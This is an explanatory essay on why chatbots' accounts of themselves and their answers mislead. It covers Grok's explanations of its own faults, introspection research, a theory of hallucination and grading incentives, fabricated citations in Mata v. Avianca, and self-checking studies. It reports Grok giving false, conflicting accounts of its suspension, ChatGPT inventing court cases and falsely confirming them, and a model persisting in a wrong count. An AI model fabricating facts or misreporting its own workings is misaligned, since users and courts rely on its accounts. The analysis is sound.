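The American Bazaar presents this as a company statement. Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) likewise attributes the explanation of a rare, temporary bug to xAI, Grok's developer. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed the combined company SpaceXAI in August.) In the OECD's database of AI incidents, the entry *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* states that xAI "acknowledged" the fault and that it has been resolved. A label shows that an AI system wrote the entry, and that system may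 well have misreported another model's text as an admission by the company.

### Who wrote the explanation

The chatbot almost certainly wrote the reply. SpaceXAI's GitHub page describes the account as "the @grok bot on X", and the bot normally replies to users who mention it. The reply answered one person's complaint, and a program could have written every line using only that complaint and the public status page.

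The account name doesn't show who wrote a post, though, because people at the company have used it too. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a long explanation appeared under the same name. Willison (2025) credits it to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler", while Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* credits the Grok team.

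The July 2025 explanation gives a starting time, about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July, and a cause, an update that brought back a set of old instructions. It states that the update was live for 16 hours and describes the team's experiments to find the particular instructions that had caused the behaviour. Someone with access to the company's systems could check each of these claims. The August 2026 reply gives no cause or starting time and mentions no tests. When an outage hit Grok and other services two weeks later, the company apologised from its own account (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*).

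The reply is also poor evidence that the company acknowledged a problem. If its account of the status page was accurate, the company's official record listed no incident. The page may have shown only that the servers were responding, which was true even while they returned gibberish. Some users reported that the gibberish continued after they refreshed, although the reply had said that regenerating usually worked.

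Journalists had made a similar mistake in January 2026, after Grok generated a sexualised image of two young girls. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Present Age, lists the headlines. Reuters wrote "Grok says", Newsweek wrote that Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

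Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) traces the apology to a user's request for "a heartfelt apology note". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced that too, dismissing the image as "just pixels". Both texts appeared under the same name, and neither shows what the company thought or planned to do. Anyone who read only the apology would have believed that a repair was under way.

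### Three accounts of one suspension

On 11 August 2025, X suspended the Grok account for less than half an hour. Users then asked Grok why, and Gizmodo (2025) collected three answers. In one, Grok blamed "inappropriate posts" and mentioned new safeguards against hate speech. In another, which Gizmodo saw only in screenshots it could not verify, Grok attributed the suspension to its statements that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. In the third, Grok denied that it had been suspended and attributed the story to misinformation.

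The denial was false, since users had seen the suspension and Musk had commented on it publicly. The other two answers can't both be right about the main reason. X had referred vaguely to inappropriate posts, which matches the first answer, but Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason for it, AFP reported.

This kind of disagreement is predictable. The suspension happened after the model's training, so the model had to rely on whatever text the system placed in its input, such as the user's question, earlier posts in the thread and perhaps search results. Different threads supplied different text, and each answer was a new series of draws. If a question contains a theory about the suspension, the answer is more likely to agree with it.

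### What a model can report about itself

A model might also draw more directly on some access to its own internal workings. Experiments from 2025 give a more complicated picture of this than Gizmodo, which rules it out by jokingly comparing asking a chatbot about its malfunction to "asking a dog to do math".

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the idea in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the strength and location of the injection were most favourable. It hardly ever reported an injection when there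 was none, so lucky guessing can't explain the result.

Another of Lindsey's tests more closely resembles a chatbot explaining its own gibberish. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation about a crooked painting and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Claude was apparently comparing the word with some trace of what it had been about to write. That trace is real evidence, but if a fault corrupts both the trace and the word, the model will give a confident but mistaken explanation.

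In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition that way in the texts the model learned from, but the model had used a different method.

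Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a stricter test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They reasoned that if a model can look inside itself, its answers to questions about grammar should match its own internal probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They tested 21 open models and found no such advantage.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices, for example between flats, according to randomly generated preferences, without ever telling the models what those preferences were. The models could still report fairly accurately how much weight they gave each feature, and further training made the reports more accurate. Techdirt's claim that no language model ever admits to anything is right about corporate admissions, but it would be too strong if it meant that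 models can report nothing true about themselves.

These experiments don't help much with a malfunction like Grok's, because they concern processes inside the model and a serving fault may lie outside it. If the sampling software drops the most probable token, the model's next step receives the resulting text but no record of what the software did. The model can see that the text is garbled and infer that something went wrong, as any reader could. The American Bazaar found no reports of gibberish from Grok on X, so the Grok that replied seems to have been working normally. It was explaining the failure of a different system, Grok Lite, and even perfect introspection could not have told it about that failure.

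Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that users who asked Gemini about its self-loathing messages in August 2025 got the reply that it had no feelings and that this was just a bug. Google had given the same explanation, but Gemini's reply doesn't confirm it, because Gemini may have found Google's statement in a search or repeated what people usually write about misbehaving software.

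A chatbot's harsh answers are no more reliable than its reassuring ones. In *Google AI turns on its maker in a brutally candid interview*, Thompson (2026) asked Google's AI why it ignored instructions and repeated itself. A chatbot risks nothing by criticising its developer, whereas an employee who criticises their company may lose their job, which can make the employee's criticism good evidence. A frustrated user's questions also make a critical answer from the chatbot more likely.

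## An invented birthday: why rare facts are guessed

On 11 May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to give just the day and month, and only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, was born in the autumn. Kalai and colleagues open their 2025 paper with this example. A model that is working properly can produce answers like these, whereas the gibberish from ChatGPT and Claude pointed to a malfunction.

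They also asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the three searched the web.

| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
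| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

The only correct entry was the university ChatGPT gave. But all three titles would look normal on a thesis in the field, and all three birthdays were valid dates in the requested format.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The paper's explanation compares judging whether a statement is valid with writing a valid one. Writing one is at least as hard, because a model that wrote only valid statements would have to give invalid ones almost no probability, and anyone could then use its probabilities to tell the two apart.

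To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in human text. The other half are errors, picked evenly at random from all the plausible errors. The model "takes" the test through its probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

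err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test items that its probabilities misclassify. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in human text. When |V|/|E| and δ are small, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in classifying test items.

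In an invented case, 1,000 people come up equally often, and every statement gives one person's birthday. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and the threshold is 2.747 in a million. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements the correct probability, 0.001. For the other 200 people it has learned only the names, so it spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over 200 × 365 = 73,000 statements, giving each a probability of 2.740 in a million.

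Those 73,000 statements fall just below the threshold, so the test classifies them all as errors, including the 200 true ones. These 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The statements above the threshold have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in human text, so δ is zero. By the inequality, the error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.003 = 0.197. The actual rate is 0.199, because a random date is right once in 365 tries.

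The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model rates one above the threshold, it writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test. True statements below the threshold need a different argument. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as human text does. The few true statements there can't account for much of it, so most of it goes to false ones.

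In the example, the model correctly gives each date a probability of 1/365, since it has no information about the person. The problem is that the system then draws one date and prints it without the 1/365. The paper mentions the alternative, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", as an example of an unnatural thing to say.

Pretraining drives δ toward zero through its logarithmic penalty. Suppose a group of statements makes up 80% of human text but the model assigns it a probability of only 70%. The average penalty is −0.8 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.3, or 0.526. Raising the model's probability to 80% lowers the penalty to 0.500, so training moves it toward 80%. This kind of calibration is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every plausible string the same probability would also have a δ of zero, even though nearly everything it wrote would be false.

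### Facts that appear once

A method that the paper credits to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a training collection, even though nobody can list them. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

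Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose answers are random and independent of one another. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer, divided by the total number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, 364 for a birthday.

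Suppose the training text mentions birthdays a billion times, and 200 million of those mentions are the only one for that person. Then the singleton rate, sr, is 0.2, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0050. A calibrated model must therefore get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong, weighted by how often each person's birthday comes up. The paper's summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, leaves out the two small terms. At the same singleton rate, the minimum error rate falls to about 8% with a million mentions, and with 10,000 the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

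The errors this theorem guarantees fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. In the proof, a model can memorise every birthday that did appear, even those mentioned only once. The number of people mentioned once matters because it indicates how many others the text missed. The paper describes an algorithm that memorises every birthday in the text and guesses the rest at random. In the example, its error rate would be at most about 20%, so the 19% lower bound is close to the best any calibrated model can do. Real models also lose or mix up some of what was in their training text, so they may do worse.

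### Why the spelling is right and the date is wrong

A figure in the 2025 paper sets examples of valid text beside examples of errors. One pair is "Greetings. How can I help?" and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" A program can learn to tell these apart because the same spellings recur in huge numbers of texts and many spelling patterns carry over to rarer words. Another pair gives birthdays for two made-up people. Mia Holdner's is 4/1, which is labeled valid, and Colin Merivale's is 8/29, which is labeled an error. Reading about other people's birthdays would not help anyone tell which date is valid.

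Letter counting falls in between because it follows a simple rule, but a model can still represent that rule badly, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting letters in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1's method fixed that error, but no method can recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

A single answer usually mixes what a model can learn with what it can't. The model can learn the pattern of "15-06", with two digits for the day and a month no higher than 12, from thousands of other dates. Only this particular day is a guess. Similarly, the model can learn from other theses how to phrase the title of an invented dissertation and how to choose a plausible university and year. It therefore gets the form right almost every time, even when the content is wrong.

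Older models got the form wrong too. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the only options are "her mind" and "his mind". It uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability, q, in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, which averages to one half for any value of q. A modern model uses the whole sentence and easily gets both right.

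In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) observe that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models, because they mostly produced gibberish. It became a serious problem only once models wrote well enough for people to believe them.

Models can also give false answers when they repeat errors from their training text or face questions unlike anything in it. Kalai and colleagues suggest "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a possible example of such a question. Better text or training might remove the causes of these errors. A birthday missing from the training text is different, because the model would lack the answer even if the text had no errors.

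### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

The theorem about rare facts doesn't fully explain the three birthdays. It applies to models that have only been pretrained, but DeepSeek-V3 was a finished assistant. The prompt had also made it easy not to answer. Kalai and colleagues look to the tests developers use to compare models to explain why models still guess after further training.

Most of those tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess scores higher on average than abstaining. A guess made with 30% confidence earns an average of 0.3 points, and even a random birthday earns 1/365 of a point.

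The 2025 paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain percentage confident, t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model's confidence is c, a guess earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the guess at 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.)

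| Confidence in the guess | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some human exams have used penalties like these, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams, but tests of language models rarely use them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. In four of the ten tests, another language model marks the answers, and it will sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

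Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, usually in special tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, because scores on tests without the penalty would otherwise outweigh it. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, t, above which a model should answer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains outscores one that often guesses only when the penalty is high. If the instructions state t, the best policy at every penalty level is to answer only when confidence exceeds t.

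The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that there is an incentive to guess. The paper reports no experiment in which a developer changed the marking and the guessing declined, so it leaves open how much of the guessing the tests cause. Developers can also reward something other than test scores during training. Still, the argument extends to assistants with search, because right-or-wrong marking rewards a guess even when a search finds nothing useful.

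### Is hallucination inevitable?

In the example with 1,000 people, suppose the model writes "I don't know" for each of the 200 whose birthdays it never learned. It then makes no errors, but the inequality still holds because δ rises to 0.2. A fifth of the model's probability now goes to "I don't know", whereas the human text in the example always states a date. Subtracting 0.2 cancels the errors that the inequality would otherwise guarantee.

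Pretraining discourages this behaviour because it penalises a model for departing from what people wrote, but later training does not necessarily do so. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show well-calibrated probabilities after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but the charts come from multiple-choice questions, and choosing one of four letters is very different from writing a date.

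Kalai and Vempala, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, write that their result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, although the title sounds like a stronger claim. The result applies to calibrated models, by which they mean models whose probabilities match reality at every level, much as it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. They note that developers already reduce hallucination in ways that make models somewhat less calibrated.

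The main example in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is an invented sentence about a woman, Alexa Wilkins, who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. For a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, "sandwich" is a good prediction after "tuna". But a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will almost always write false ones, however good its predictions are. If half of the sentences of this kind in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of those it writes.

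The older theorem gives a weaker bound for birthdays. From the share of facts that appear once, it subtracts, among other terms, 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays that term is 300/364, or 0.82, so if the share is 0.2, the bound falls below zero. The theorem is useful for facts like the tuna sandwich, where possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The 2025 version replaces this term with 2/364, requires calibration at only one threshold, and allows for questions and for "I don't know".

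Neither theorem covers every false answer. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on arithmetic, or on facts that appear several times in the training text. References to most published articles also appear several times, so the common problem of invented citations must have another cause.

Kalai and colleagues dispute the view that hallucination can't be eliminated, and give as a counterexample a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can look up the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, for example, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. For the view they dispute, they cite the 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, and articles by Lauren Leffer in Scientific American and Nicola Jones in Nature.

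Logically, this settles the matter. It also deals with arguments from problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a strong code, because "I don't know" is a valid reply to those too. But nobody would use that system as an assistant, and people usually want to know whether a model can answer a wide range of questions without fabricating. Theoretical work that the 2025 paper cites, including a 2024 paper by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can avoid errors by saying less, and tests of current models measure how much less.

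### How often models guess in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites the grading argument as a reason for this design. The current version has 3,000 open questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which models must answer from memory, without tools. The designers filtered the questions to be hard for leading models, so the error rates don't carry over to everyday use.

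The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5. The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although only 20% of its replies were false.

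On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The next table breaks down the results for four models. Some figures are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is less certain and could be from 51% to 63%.

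| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Gemini 4 Argon is a much better counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable than a database with a calculator, because it is a general-purpose model and gave a false answer to only about one question in 50. But it left about half the questions without a full answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answered far more questions correctly, but when it lacked the right answer, it guessed more than half the time. Anyone who wants as few false statements as possible would choose Argon, while someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable.

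A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, in third place with 8%.

Guessing was much more common a year earlier. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder listed hallucination rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. Google's rate then fell by 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, so comparisons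 between the old and new versions of the test are only approximate.

These falls came after a prominent test began to penalise guessing, as we would expect from the grading argument. Developers also changed much else that year, so this is weak evidence that the test caused the falls. But the incentive to guess has certainly weakened. In Artificial Analysis's main index of model ability, correct answers on this test count for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate counts for 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, a guess raises the expected total only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of just under 60%. If only correct answers counted, any guess would raise it.

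OpenAI's rate has since risen again, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same version of the test. The rate can rise even if the newer model gives no more false answers. For example, the model that got 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declined 20 has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50%. If its successor learns the answers to six of the declined questions and changes in no other way, it still gets 20 wrong but declines only 14, so its rate rises to 20/34, or 59%.

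## Invented court cases: why asking the model to confirm is a weak check

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask the chatbot to confirm it. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had invented was real, and ChatGPT replied that the decision "does indeed exist". The lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example of AI fabrication in court, and the judge's findings describe the invented decisions in detail.

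### The brief in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had filed it after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) explains that Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first asked it for an argument, which it supplied without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support" and later to "show me more cases", and it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the brief for flow and grammar, did not look at any of the decisions it cited, and filed it on 1 March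 2023.

One of the inventions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation has the correct legal form. It points to volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, page 1339, and to a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The details do not match the records:

| Part of the decision | What ChatGPT wrote | What the records show |
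|---|---|---|
| Party | Varghese | No party of that name in the court's electronic files, which begin in 2010 |
| Citation | 925 F.3d 1339 | Belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, from another appeals court |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum, Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham belongs to another appeals court |
| A supporting case | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* begins on that page |

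As with the invented birthdays, the model had learned the pattern and guessed the particulars.

Castel calls the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". Each sentence is readable, but the sentences don't fit together. The decision starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent. A careful reader of the opening passages of *Varghese* could have seen that something was wrong, even without a law library.

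On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT to show him the *Varghese* opinion, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes a reply that begins "Certainly!" On 25 April the lawyers gave the court excerpts that ChatGPT had written. In June the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion.

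### What ChatGPT's confirmation was worth

Schwartz's screenshots show that he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases.

It is unclear whether these replies misled him. In his 25 May affidavit, he implied he had asked the model before giving the cases or their text to the court. In a 6 June declaration, he wrote that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected *Varghese* was fake. He wrote that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

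Schwartz had also tried a much better check. He knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation. He searched for *Varghese* and could not find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to get, although its citation was to the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions. The search gave him the right answer from an independent source, but he disregarded it when deciding what to file, so he had not verified the case.

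ChatGPT confirmed the case by the same process that had invented it. The model computed its answer token by token from the whole conversation, including Schwartz's question and the model's own earlier description of *Varghese* with a court, a year and a page number. In ordinary writing, references that detailed are nearly always to real cases, so "yes" was probably the likelier continuation. ChatGPT generated the statement that *Varghese* was on Westlaw in the same way, without searching Westlaw.

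A confirmation is useful only if the model confirms real cases much more often than invented ones. Suppose 60 of 100 citations are real, and the model confirms 98% of the real ones and 90% of the invented ones. It then confirms about 59 real cases and 36 invented ones. A confirmed citation has a 62% chance of being real, barely higher than the 60% before asking. A denial is more informative, because about 77% of the citations the model denies are invented. If a database search instead finds 97% of the real cases and wrongly matches 1% of the invented ones, a citation it matches has a 99% chance of being real.

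The wording of a request can also shape what the model invents. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* notes that fictional case law often favours the person who asked for it. Schwartz had asked for cases in which a bankruptcy paused the time limit, and the model supplied them.

### Court filings since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI fabrications. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

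Charlotin's count of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but a database of court decisions leaves out any fabrication that nobody noticed. If newer models make errors that are harder to spot, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

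Courts have also become harsher. On 5 February 2026, in the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the New York federal judge Katherine Polk Failla ended a company's defence because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept filing false AI-generated citations. Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes a brief he filed in June 2025 as "peppered with false citations", and he filed more despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. Moreno (2026), in *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*, quotes her finding that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". Her objection, as quoted by Law360, was that Feldman "refuses to verify those submissions", not that he used AI for research and writing.

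In another case, *Whiting*, the lawyers hadn't checked their citations, so the judges had to verify every one themselves, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The judges ordered the lawyers to pay more than $30,000 towards the other side's legal fees and fined each of them $15,000.

### "Seventeen" and the three e's

In September 2026 ChatGPT failed in the opposite way, by keeping a wrong answer when challenged. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three instead of four, spelled out the word letter by letter, and still counted three, despite Husk's repeated objections.

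DeepSeek-R1 counted letters correctly by spelling the word out. ChatGPT's voice mode produced the same kind of evidence but did not change its count. Schwartz made a similar mistake when he searched for *Varghese*, found nothing and cited it anyway.

By then, the number three had also appeared in the conversation several times. A model's own earlier errors can make later ones more likely, which may be part of why the error persisted, although we can't tell from the video. The voice model had already got this word wrong in July, just after its release, when Husk asked the same question and it answered "two", according to Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*.

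ChatGPT also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee corrected this, explaining that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in the video. OpenAI wrote at the launch that the stronger model would be GPT-5.5 and would be updated over time (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *Introducing GPT-Live*). GPT-6 may have been the stronger model by September, which would explain where the name came from. Like Grok when it explained its suspension, the voice model had only its training and the text in its input to go on.

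Husk asked why an objection from the user didn't make the voice model consult the stronger model, and the employee called this a "good point". ChatGPT confirmed that *Varghese* was real when Schwartz questioned it, and kept its answer of three when Husk contradicted it. Both replies sound confident, but neither model had checked its answer against anything that could correct it. A program that counts letters would have given Husk the right number.

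### When self-checking helps

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models review their answers to reasoning problems and try again. Without outside feedback, the revised answers were generally no better than the first ones, and often worse. Some earlier experiments had reported gains, but they had relied on an outside check, using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

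Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results, showing that models can sometimes judge whether their own answers are correct. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether such a judgment adds anything to the probabilities the model has already computed.

Phalod gave five small open models multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which requires knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability counted as the model's answer. The same model then received the question with that answer and had to judge whether the answer was "True" or "False". Phalod used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence after self-checking and compared it with the confidence implied by the option scores.

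The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Test | Option scores | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
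| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Qwen-7B's gain on ARC-Challenge is impressive, but its option scores were little better than chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. Two other models also gained substantially on that test. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's self-check usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. The check's wording also mattered. When Phalod presented it as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

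One likely reason for the difference between the tests is that a model that has learned a misconception will use it both to answer the question and to judge the answer. A second look is more likely to catch a slip in reasoning. Phalod suggests something similar but cautions that the two tests don't cleanly separate these kinds of error. Even where self-checking helped, it was not always worth the extra step. Adding up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, without averaging them, often gave a better confidence signal on TruthfulQA and needed no second question. These models are also far weaker than the assistants most people use, and they chose from listed options, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading assistant would judge a citation it had just written.

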